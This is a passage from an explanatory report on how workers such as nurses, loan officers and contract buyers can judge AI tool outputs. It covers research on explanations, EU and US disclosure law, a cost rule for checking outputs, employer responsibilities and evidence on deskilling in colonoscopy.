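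The results on feedback suggest that explanations could also help people who have learned, over many answers, where a tool tends to fail. Fok and Weld focus on checking one answer at a time, but they mention photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. These photographers don't verify each setting, because they have learned from earlier pictures that the camera gets snow wrong and they can see the snow. A nurse might similarly learn that the ward score is usually too high when most of it comes from the breathing rate of a patient with lung disease. An explanation showing the breathing rate's share could then help her, even though she still could not verify that night's score. If Berger and colleagues are right about feedback, "only verification helps" is too strict a rule for people who use the same tool every day.

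The account is most useful for seeing what an explanation can settle. A clear path through the maze proves that there is a way out, but a blocked path doesn't prove that there is none. Likewise, a page reference can confirm that the buyer's contract contains a penalty clause, but not that it contains none. The nurse's score is a prediction, so no explanation can verify it in advance.

Fok and Weld also conclude that for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful, as long as it lets the person check the answer. The sum of 36 and 59 was such a case. But people may remember an explanation after the decision. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style. Some worked without AI, some had only the AI's advice, and others had the advice with either a correct or an incorrect explanation. The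 incorrect explanations gave wrong reasons for correct advice. They made people perform worse both while using the AI and when they later classified buildings without it, because people had picked up faulty rules for identifying styles. A trainee who learns her job from a tool's explanations could do the same, and anyone who checked only her answers wouldn't notice while the tool was still giving her the right ones.

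## What does the law require users to be told?

Neither the European Union (EU) nor the United States gives workers in general a right to know how an AI tool reached its answer. Under EU law, the company that supplies certain tools must inform the organisation that uses them. That organisation must prepare its staff and, for some decisions, give the people affected an explanation if they demand one. For the ward score, the software company would have a duty to the hospital, and the hospital would have duties to the nurse and the patient. Each duty calls for different information, so a "right to explanation" that helps a patient or a borrower may not help the person using the tool.

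### What the supplier must tell the hospital

The main EU law is the AI Act of 2024, which calls a tool's supplier the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Most of the Act's information duties concern high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The second is AI for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring and deciding who gets credit. The ward score would probably be high-risk as a medical device, and a bank's loan tool would be high-risk because of its use. A chatbot that summarises supply contracts would normally fall into neither group.

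Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that the deployer can understand. The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what the instructions must contain, and much of it is information the nurse did not have at three in the morning.

| Question about the ward score | What the instructions must contain | When |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for, and when could using it be dangerous? | Its intended purpose and the known or foreseeable risks | Always |
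| How accurate is it? | The accuracy found in testing, the measures used, and circumstances that could change it | Always |
| Does it work for patients with lung disease? | Its performance for specific groups | "When appropriate" |
| Which measurements go in, and whose records trained it? | Specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the data sets | "When appropriate" |
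| What does 72 mean? | Information for interpreting the output | "Where applicable" |
| Why did this patient get 72? | Any technical features that help to explain the output | "Where applicable" |

Under the conditions in the last column, a provider could argue that figures for lung patients are not "appropriate", and the hospital might not find out what it was missing. The last row seems to require a description of any explanation features the system has, but doesn't seem to require the system to have them. Even the accuracy figure could mislead. Epic and its critics got different results for the same sepsis model partly because they defined sepsis differently, and Article 13 requires the measures of accuracy but does not expressly require the provider to say how it defined the illness.

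Article 13 also requires, more generally, that a high-risk system be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Desmoulin (2024), in *The black box and the physician*, asks whether this could rule out tools based on deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. She also considers a milder reading, under which a medical tool would comply if the provider disclosed its purpose, design, training data and testing. The milder reading fits the wording better, because a nurse can interpret a score and use it properly without following the calculation. But the Act does not define "sufficiently transparent", so regulators and courts will have to decide which reading applies.

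### What the hospital must do for its staff

The instructions go to the deployer, which the Act defines as whoever uses the system under its own authority. In the nurse's case, that is the hospital rather than the nurse herself. Desmoulin notices this gap and suggests that doctors might count as deployers even when a hospital employs them, because their professional ethics require them to be independent. That argument would be harder to make for a nurse who has to follow the hospital's threshold, and harder still for a bank clerk.

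Staff therefore depend mainly on what their employer does. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024). The authority requirement could help the branch managers who had to defend loan refusals they could not change. If their bank made them the overseers, it would have to let them act on their doubts. But the same article leaves the bank free to organise its own staff, so it could assign oversight to a team at head office, and the branch managers would still be unable to change the refusals.

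Under Article 14, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables those overseers to understand its capacities and limitations and notice when it is behaving unexpectedly. They must also be able to interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

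Making users aware of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether it is enough to require awareness without regulating the bias itself. They also object that the Act concentrates on providers, although the setting where people use a tool can also cause the bias. A breast radiologist with three minutes for each patient may know all about automation bias and still have no time to check the tool's output. Article 14 also mentions only over-reliance. At Urbanside, most radiologists in two departments ignored their tools, and a warning about automation bias could have made them do so more often.

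Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must also tell the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be "subject to the use of" the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. This wording fits workers whom a system schedules or scores better than a nurse who uses one on her patients, so the nurse may not be entitled to this notice. Employers need only tell workers that they will use the system, not how it works. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 92* adds that the duty does not replace other laws on informing and consulting workers. Where those laws apply, staff may be able to ask for more information.

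### Training for everyone else

The buyer's chatbot is probably not high-risk, so Articles 13, 14 and 26 will not help her. Article 4, on AI literacy, does apply to her firm because it covers all providers and deployers of AI systems. *AI literacy*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the Act's definition of the term as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks.

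The EU weakened this duty in July 2026. The original article required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, instead requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know and how they will use the tools. Organisations need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The regulation's introduction gives the cost to smaller businesses as one reason for the change, and argues that strict obligations do not suit every kind of organisation.

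The buyer's firm could probably comply by offering a suitable course, even if she finished it without knowing that running her prompt again may give a different summary. That is a low standard, but an employer would still struggle to justify giving staff a chatbot with no guidance. The regulation also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance, which may help workers point out what their employer has not done.

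### When the duties begin

Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14, 26 or 86.

| Article | Who owes the duty, and to whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers, to their staff | 2 February 2025; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
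| 13, instructions for use | Provider, to deployer | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit; 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
| 14, human oversight | Provider, for the benefit of the people who oversee the system | The same two dates |
| 26, use, oversight and notice to workers | Deployer, partly to its staff | The same two dates |
| 86, explanation of a decision | Deployer, to the person affected | 2 August 2026 on paper, but see below |

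Many tools will remain outside these rules even after those dates. The Act covers a high-risk system lawfully put on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly. According to the Omnibus's introduction, this exemption extends to new copies of the same model. If the company first sells its ward score in 2027, a hospital could buy a copy in 2029 and have no right to the Article 13 instructions, provided the design had not changed significantly. This gives the company a reason to put off a redesign even if the model needs one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

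Medical devices may also face lighter requirements. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit requirements such as Articles 13 and 14 where existing product law protects people equally well, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements. A hospital that wants the information in the table above should therefore ask for it in the contract rather than rely on the law.

### What the patient or customer can ask

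Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision relies on a high-risk system from the list of sensitive uses, has legal or similarly serious effects, and in their view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A refused borrower could use this right, but a patient normally could not use it for the ward score, because medical devices are in the other group of high-risk systems.

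The starting date of Article 86 is less clear than the others. The Omnibus delayed three sections of the Act, and Article 86 is not in any of them, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But one of the delayed sections contains the rules that make a system high-risk, and those rules do not apply until December 2027. It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the EU's main privacy law, gives people a similar right. When a computer alone makes an important decision about them, they are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about what this meant. As Desmoulin recounts, some read it as a right to have a particular decision explained. Others replied that the binding articles promise only general information about the system, and that the clearest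 reference to an explanation is in a recital, an introductory comment with no binding force.

The EU Court of Justice settled much of this dispute on 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her as a poor credit risk. She asked the credit agency for the logic behind the assessment. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from her data.

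The Court held that the agency could not satisfy this by sending the customer a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have passed if you had lived at your address for two years". If the agency considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

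The words "actually applied" also seem to require an explanation to be faithful to what the system did. An agency that gave a plausible reason its system had not used would not be explaining the procedure it applied to the person's data. Counterfactual explanations have an advantage here, because the agency can easily test whether they are true of its system.

The GDPR right at issue in the ruling covers only decisions made entirely by automated means, so it normally does not apply when a nurse considers a score and then decides for herself. But a person's formal approval may not be enough to avoid the law. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. A bank whose staff nearly always follow the score could fall under the same principle.

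These rights belong to the customer, but they could also help workers like the loan officer, who could only apologise to his friend because he had no reason to give him. A bank that must explain refusals to customers has to obtain the reasons, and it would make little sense to keep them from the staff who serve those customers.

### The American rules for health care

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, but it regulates AI more extensively in health care than in most fields. One set of federal rules covers what hospital record systems display about predictive tools, and another covers which tools need approval as medical devices.

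Most US hospitals use electronic record systems that the federal government has certified. Under a 2024 rule, a certified system must make 31 items of information available about each predictive tool its developer supplies with it. Developers had to comply by the start of 2025. The items include the tool's purpose, uses the developer warns against, the measurements it uses, how the developer checked it for unfairness, how well it performed in tests, whether anyone validated it externally, and how often it is updated. For some items, including external validation, the system may instead state that no information is available. A hospital that saw this would know that it had to run its own test.

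The list has two important gaps. It covers only tools from the record system's developer, so a hospital that connects another company's ward score may have to collect the facts itself. The system also need only show the descriptions to a limited set of identified users. If those users are the hospital's data team, the nurse would have to ask them for the information.

In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements, which it calls "model cards", as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation. The proposal does not change hospitals' or developers' obligations until the department issues a final rule. That can happen at any time, so hospitals should check the current regulation before assuming their next system will include the list.

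A 2016 law exempts decision-support software from medical device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four conditions. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Another excludes software that analyses medical images, so the tools at Urbanside could not have qualified even if their reasoning had been fully explained.

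The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. To make independent review possible, it recommends a plain-language account of what goes into the software, how it produces its recommendations, what data the developers used and how well it did in testing. The software should also point out missing or unusual data about the patient, such as the pulse of 150 recorded by the loose sensor. The FDA considers independent review unrealistic when a clinician must decide urgently, because she would not have time for it. An alarm that a patient is rapidly getting worse would therefore probably be regulated as a device.

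A company whose software is too opaque to meet this condition can still apply to sell it as a medical device, and the FDA then examines the evidence that it is safe and works. So American law accepts software if either the clinician can review its basis or a regulator has reviewed the product. London's argument for relying on good test results supports the second option, though the nurse using an approved device may still know very little about it.

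### What lawyers and physicians want explained

Desmoulin compared the legal debate with what medical professionals said they wanted. She examined legal texts published in French and English between 2016 and 2024. Her team held 15 interviews with people working on cancer in four French cities, including doctors, a biochemist and specialists in medical computing. The interviews were open-ended, so opacity came up without prompting. Seven neurologists also completed a 52-question evaluation of a prototype for choosing multiple sclerosis treatments.

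The legal texts focused mainly on the algorithm and its "logic", and some argued that the law should exclude tools nobody can explain. The professionals also worried about opacity, and several spoke of black boxes, but they did not conclude that hospitals should reject such tools. They cared more about the data that went in and whether the results were right. One oncologist wanted doctors to know which patients were in the training data, just as they know which patients a drug trial admitted. He feared that people would use models on kinds of patients the data did not include.

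A tool can be more open without being explainable. A radiologist who compared two tools for reading mammograms found one very opaque and the other "a little more open" because its makers had told her what its numbers meant. If it circled a spot and displayed 63%, then 63% of such images in the company's database had been cancer. She still did not know how the network recognised those images but, unlike the nurse with her 72, she knew what the number meant.

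Testing mattered just as much to them. An oncologist said he invited IBM to demonstrate Watson for Oncology to a room of specialists. He gave it four or five cases, and the specialists could see that three of its answers were wrong. The neurologists cited comparison with published data and checks by expert centres as reasons to trust their prototype. All of them wanted its "Explanation of results" section, which covered the sources, the databases and different ways of displaying the prediction, but not how the algorithm worked.

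The professionals also thought hospitals did not have to choose between explainable and opaque methods, and several projects combined the two. One team paired a network that looks for the origin of a tumour with an explainable system built from the published literature on laboratory tests. A doctor has more reason to accept a result when both systems agree, and if they disagree, the explainable one may suggest where the error lies. Combining the methods is less demanding than Rudin's proposal to replace the black box, but it leaves the doctor with a harder case when the two systems conflict.

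According to Desmoulin, the professionals wanted an explanation of the medical reasoning behind the tool, including why its designers chose certain data. She thinks Article 13 fits these wishes better than the GDPR does, because it requires information about data and performance. She does not conclude, however, that explanations are unimportant or that proof of effectiveness is enough. A 2021 French law takes a more direct approach by requiring designers of certain medical algorithms to make their operation explainable to users, but when Desmoulin wrote, the government had not issued the decree needed to put it into effect.

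She acknowledges that everyone in her study was involved in developing medical AI. They could ask a data scientist what a number meant, and some had helped choose the training data. Nurses who receive a finished product have no such access, so they might care more about explanations of individual scores. The interviewees also said nothing about informing patients, which is the subject of much of the legal literature. This may only be because their projects were at an early stage, but it is a reason not to let professionals' wishes alone decide what the law requires.

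### Whether disclosure works

A legal duty to disclose helps the nurse only if the supplier provides the information, it reaches her, and she decides better because of it. Evidence from before the American list took effect suggests that suppliers may leave out a lot when the law does not specify what to include. In 2022, Jonathan Lu and colleagues compared Epic's documents for 12 prediction models with published guidelines for such documents and found that they covered fewer than half of the recommended items. A compulsory list should fill some of those gaps, but a supplier can still complete every field with answers too vague to use.

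People may also not read what they receive. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most people never opened the links beside a chatbot's answers, though doing so took only one click. Instructions on a hospital's internal website are harder to reach, and a nurse on a night shift has less time than a volunteer. The comparison is indirect, because a hospital can teach its staff the important points once, and nobody needs to reread a manual before each decision.

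Usefulness is the hardest of the three to establish. Desmoulin's interviews show that professionals want information about data and testing, but not that they make better decisions when they have it. No one can have measured the effect of Article 13 either, because it does not yet apply. A hospital could run a test by giving nurses on some randomly chosen wards a one-page summary about its own ward score. It could then compare how often nurses with and without the summary acted on scores that proved right and on scores that proved wrong. If the summary only made nurses more willing to believe the score, it would have the same fault as many of the explanations in the experiments.

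## What does a worker need to know to decide how to use a tool?

A one-page summary of the ward score would help the nurse only if it contained the facts she needs to decide what to do with a score. Seven things are worth finding out about any AI tool, and most of them can be learned without seeing inside the model.

| What to find out | Why it matters | Does it require seeing inside the model? |
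|---|---|---|
| What task did anyone test it on? | A tool can be good at one task and dangerous at a similar one, like the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk | No |
| How often is it wrong on cases like mine? | An overall error rate can hide a group for which the tool does badly | No |
| What kinds of mistake does it make? | Missed emergencies and false alarms call for different precautions | Not to count known kinds, but it helps in finding unsuspected ones |
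| What information did it have? | The worker can correct a wrong entry, and can tell whether what she has noticed is new | Not for a list of the inputs, but yes for how the model used them |
| When did it last change? | Test results for an old version may not apply to the new one | No |
| How can I check an output? | Some mistakes take a minute to find and others take an hour | No |
| Who answers for a mistake? | That person needs the time and the power to prevent it | No |

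"Cases like mine" covers the workplace as well as the type of patient or contract. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting about AI convened by the medical journal JAMA. Its co-authors include Alex John London, who defended relying on test results. The paper notes that a sepsis alarm may work differently in an emergency department and on a ward, or in a teaching hospital and a community hospital. The alarm's effect also depends on how the screen presents it and how well the staff are trained. A figure from another hospital may therefore be wrong for this one even if the patients are similar.

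The date of the last change is less useful for a tool that keeps learning. John Howard of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health points out in *Algorithms and the future of work* (2022) that some algorithms can change how they decide while people are using them. For such a tool, a worker needs results from the past few weeks.

Howard traces the risks of algorithms to three main sources: bad data, faulty design or coding, and users who disregard a tool's limits. The nurse can do little about the data or the design, and she can respect the limits only if somebody has told her what they are.

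### When is a check worth making?

Suppose an output has a chance p of being wrong, and a mistake that nobody catches costs L. Accepting the output unchecked then costs p × L on average. A check costs c and finds the mistake, if there is one, with probability d. With a check, the average cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × d × L > c

Suppose 5% of a tool's outputs are wrong, a check finds 80% of the mistakes, an uncaught mistake costs £500, and a check costs £10 of someone's time. Checking an output saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × £500 = £20, which is more than the £10 it costs, so the worker should check. If only 1% of the outputs are wrong, a check saves an average of £4, and she should skip it. Checking breaks even when 2.5% of the outputs are wrong.

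The rule assumes that a check never persuades anyone to reject a right answer, and that a person who finds a mistake can do something about it. For a branch manager who finds a wrong refusal but cannot change it, d is effectively zero. The rule also uses averages, which suits a firm that makes hundreds of small decisions, but a firm that one mistake could ruin should check more than the rule suggests. L has to include losses to other people, such as the patient, or the worker will check too little.

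Workers can usually estimate c and L well enough, but p is hard to estimate when the tool is a black box. Even if the supplier has published an average error rate, the worker cannot tell whether the output in front of her is one of the doubtful ones.

Suppose the tool's 5% average error rate comes from 80 easy cases in every 100, where it is wrong 1% of the time, and 20 hard ones, where it is wrong 21% of the time. A check costs £10 and prevents an average loss of £4 on an easy case and £84 on a hard one. A worker who can't tell the cases apart should check all 100, which costs £1,000 and prevents £2,000 of losses. If she can tell them apart, she should check only the 20 hard ones, which costs £200 and prevents £1,680 of losses, leaving her £480 better off. She can do this without knowing how the model works, as long as she knows that it does badly on, say, scanned contracts or patients with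 lung disease.

### Narrowing down the error rate

A worker can start by testing the tool on cases whose answers she already knows. A short trial will reveal a bad tool but cannot prove that a tool is good. A tool that is wrong 10% of the time has only about a 4% chance of getting 30 cases in a row right, so 30 right answers are good evidence that the tool is better than that. But a tool that is wrong 2.5% of the time, the point at which checking becomes worthwhile in the example, would get all 30 right nearly half the time. It would take about 120 right answers in a row to be equally confident that the error rate is below 2.5%. One buyer is unlikely to test 120 contracts, but a purchasing department could.

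The trial should include awkward cases as well as typical ones, and the department should repeat at least part of it when the provider changes the model.

After that, a department can estimate p from a log, which needs to record the output, the version of the tool, whether anyone checked, and what turned out to be true. If people check only the outputs they already doubt, the log will contain no mistakes from the outputs they trusted, and those will look safer than they are. The department can avoid this by also checking a random sample, perhaps one output in twenty, including some that the rule would leave unchecked. Each of these checks may not be worth doing on its own, but together they keep the estimate of p from being biased.

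The people using the tool also need to be told the results. Experiments suggest but do not prove that people work better with an AI when they learn which of its answers were right.

### The ward score

Here is how the list might look for the ward score, with invented answers.

The company tested how well the score predicts which adults on general wards will get worse within a day. Nobody tested it for deciding whom to send home, so a low score is no reason to discharge a patient early. In the hospital's own records, six in ten patients with a score of 70 or more got worse, but among those who also had chronic lung disease, only three in ten did. Most of the patients the score missed had blood tests more than twelve hours old. The score uses pulse, breathing, temperature, blood pressure and blood tests, but not the nurses' notes. The hospital's figures date from after the company last changed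 the score, in March. A nurse can check the score by repeating the measurements and looking at the patient. The hospital is responsible for the threshold of 70, and the nurse is responsible for what she does at the bedside.

At three in the morning, the nurse sees a score of 72 for a man with lung disease. She estimates from the list that his chance of getting worse is closer to 30% than 60%. She counts his breaths and gets the same figure as the screen. He is also confused, which he wasn't at midnight. The score doesn't include confusion, so this is new evidence. She calls the doctor, still not knowing how the network arrived at 72.

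Loss on a ward is hard to measure in money, but the hospital can work out how much nursing time it takes to find one patient who is getting worse without setting off the alarm. In the earlier example of an alarm on two wards, the alarm stayed silent for 884 routine patients, of whom two got worse. Giving each of them an extra five-minute check would take about 74 hours, or 37 hours for each patient found, even if every check worked. On the ward for very ill people, the alarm stayed silent for 740 patients and missed 20, so the same check would take about three hours for each patient found. The hospital might reasonably add the check there and not on the routine ward.

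### The contract summary

The buyer's firm would fill in the list differently. It has to do its own testing, because the chatbot's provider is unlikely to have tested it on the firm's kind of contract. Suppose the firm tries the chatbot on 120 old contracts whose termination terms its lawyers have already listed, and finds that it misstates a term in 2% of them and leaves out a penalty in 4%. The firm also has to check which documents the chatbot was given. If the buyer uploaded the main contract but not the annexes, the summary could not have included a penalty in an annex.

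The two kinds of mistake need different checks. Opening the cited page takes two minutes, or £1 of her time at £30 an hour, and finds 95% of misstated terms. If a misstated term would cost £2,000, this check is worth £38. Finding a missing penalty means reading the whole contract, which takes an hour and a half, or £45 of her time. If that finds 90% of missing penalties and a typical penalty is £5,000, reading the contract is worth £180 for the penalties alone, so she should do it. On a small contract where the penalty could be only £500, reading is worth £18, so she can rely on the summary and the cited page.

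Since nobody can check an agent's letter once it has been sent, the firm can use the same calculation to decide in advance what the agent may do alone. It could let the agent send reminders about late deliveries, where a mistake would call for an apology, and require the buyer's approval for anything that ends a contract or commits money.

### What only the employer can supply

The nurse cannot compare a year of scores with outcomes, and the buyer cannot give herself an extra hour and a half for each contract. They depend on their employers for local testing, time to check, training, a way to report errors and a say in how the tool is used. Each of these has a good case behind it, but not much direct evidence.

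Local testing has the best evidence behind it. Comparing the Epic sepsis model's predictions with one hospital's records exposed a weakness that hundreds of hospitals might otherwise have missed. Many employers would struggle to do more than this. Angus and colleagues quote Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, who does not believe that any US health system can validate an AI algorithm once it is in clinical use. He is probably too pessimistic about counting right and wrong predictions, which the Michigan researchers managed, but his view is more plausible for the harder question of whether patients do better because of the tool. Angus and colleagues say that answering that question can cost more than developing the tool did, and that few AI tools have been through a randomised trial. They also say that hospitals rarely run quick randomised comparisons of their software, although insurers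 and other industries do so routinely. The trial of a one-page summary on some wards but not others would be one such comparison.

Time to check matters because the person who spends time on a check may not be the one who benefits. Suppose a ten-minute check would save a clerk's firm £20 on average but make him miss his daily target. He has a good reason to skip it. The employer can fix this by counting checks as part of the job. There seem to be no trials of whether protected checking time reduces mistakes, though the radiologists at Urbanside who had less than three minutes per patient did the least checking.

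Angus and colleagues regard staff training as part of the tool, and warn that poor training could make the tool much less effective. This is their judgement rather than a trial result. Given the experiments on feedback, the most promising training would probably have staff practise on real cases, including some where the tool was wrong, and tell them the correct answer after each one.

A way to report errors lets workers combine what they notice. One buyer who finds a missing penalty may assume it was chance. If eleven buyers report the same thing, and nine of the contracts were scans, the firm learns to check scanned contracts. This only works if someone reads the reports and tells the staff about any patterns.

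Evidence on giving staff a say comes mostly from interviews, which cannot show that consulting them leads to better decisions. Lee and colleagues interviewed workers, some of whom took their assignments from a scheduling system. A crew member at a chain said that staff followed the system for a while after each inspection and then went back to doing what they wanted. A supply chain analyst complained that ignoring such a system "breaks everything for everyone else". Lee and colleagues note that managers could see how the assignments fitted together but workers could not. They recommend that organisations ask three questions before introducing a tool: where in the chain of decisions it will be used, who will have to answer for its output, and what those people will need as a result. Nurses could help with the last question, since they know which alarms arrive during the drug round.

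### Reviewing a tool before it arrives

NIOSH's commentaries focus on what should happen before staff start using a tool. In *Artificial intelligence: Implications for the future of work* (2019), Howard, giving his own views rather than the institute's, calls for a thorough safety and health review of the benefits and risks of any AI system an employer is considering. He also suggests that developers add explanations people can understand, to make decision-support systems more acceptable. That suggestion calls for caution, because in experiments since then, explanations often made people accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

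A 2024 commentary summarised by the CDC describes five ways to carry out such a review. Employers and safety specialists can verify the system themselves, evaluate it with its developer, bring in an independent auditor, choose a certified product, or assemble detailed evidence that the system is safe to operate in their workplace. Each has a drawback. Few employers have the skills to verify a system. Auditing standards for AI are still developing, and the supplier may protect some components as trade secrets. Certification will spread only if customers demand it or governments require it. Employers who choose the last option will find very little detailed guidance on how to evaluate the risks of AI at work, according to the commentary.

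The summary also warns that a design fault may not show up until people start using the system, and may then be hard to trace to its source in the algorithm. Even a thorough review beforehand cannot replace error reports from staff. Both commentaries are expert opinion, and neither tests whether employers who follow the advice have fewer accidents.

### Blame for the nearest person

When something goes wrong, the worker closest to the tool is easy to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. She uses "moral crumple zone" for cases where people hold someone responsible who had only limited control over what the system did. The term comes from the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the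 human in a moral crumple zone takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Howard applies this to AI at work. He argues that blaming the nearest worker without examining what the system did is potentially unfair and a "one-dimensional approach to safety". It is also a poor way to prevent the next accident. If the hospital disciplines the nurse for ignoring a 72, but the real cause was that nine in ten alarms that month had been false, the next nurse will face the same problem.

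Elish's cases are famous accidents, so they show how misplaced blame can arise but not how often it does. Workers are sometimes at fault. A buyer who had the contract open, a free afternoon and a list of the chatbot's usual mistakes should answer for a penalty she didn't look for. An investigator can ask whether the worker could have known the output was doubtful, had time to check it and could have overruled it. If any answer is no, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever chose the tool, set the targets or withheld the information.

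An employer can make this fairer by deciding in advance who is responsible for what and by recording what the worker saw on screen. Without that record, an investigator who knows how the case ended may struggle to believe that the score looked ordinary at the time. Fair treatment probably also improves error reporting, because people who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet.

### Losing the skill needed to check

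The checking rule treats d, the chance that a check finds a mistake, as fixed, but d depends on the worker's skill, which may decline if the tool does the work. In the £500 example, if d fell from 80% to 30%, a check would be worth £7.50 and cost £10. Under the rule, the worker would then stop checking, even though the tool was making as many mistakes as before.

The best-known evidence that this could happen comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 of these examinations. Late in 2021, their four clinics introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial, the tool was on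 some days and off others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

Before the AI tool was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused when it is off. That would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, which seems more likely than doctors with an average of 27 years' experience forgetting how to recognise an adenoma in three months.

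The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been more rushed or seen different kinds of patient. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, added seasonal variation as a possible explanation and found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

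One of the study's figures supports these doubts. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. If something other than AI had lowered detection overall, the rates with and without AI would both have fallen. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that some of the benefit reported in earlier trials may have come from doctors doing worse on the days without AI. Anyone who compared only the later months would see 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, and conclude that AI helps.

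A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period when they had an AI tool. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
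|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the tool. Once it was removed, neither group's performance was detectably different from its starting level, after adjusting for the kinds of patients the less experienced doctors saw.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. However, their trial does not rule out a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in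 the last phase. The trial also ran for more than three years, long enough that ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

Neither study covers people who have never worked without the tool. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 examinations before the trial began. In 2019, Howard warned that training new safety specialists to rely solely on black-box systems could cause the whole profession to lose its skills. A trainee buyer who has only read summaries may not recognize a penalty clause under another name.

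Employers can watch for this by measuring d directly. The buyer's firm could warn staff that some summaries will contain deliberate omissions, mix a few into the ordinary work, and count how many omissions staff catch. It could also have trainees read some contracts in full before they see the summary. In medicine, the less experienced Norwegian doctors found fewer polyps without the tool, so trainees who work without it could miss polyps in patients. A hospital could avoid that by having them practise on recorded examinations.
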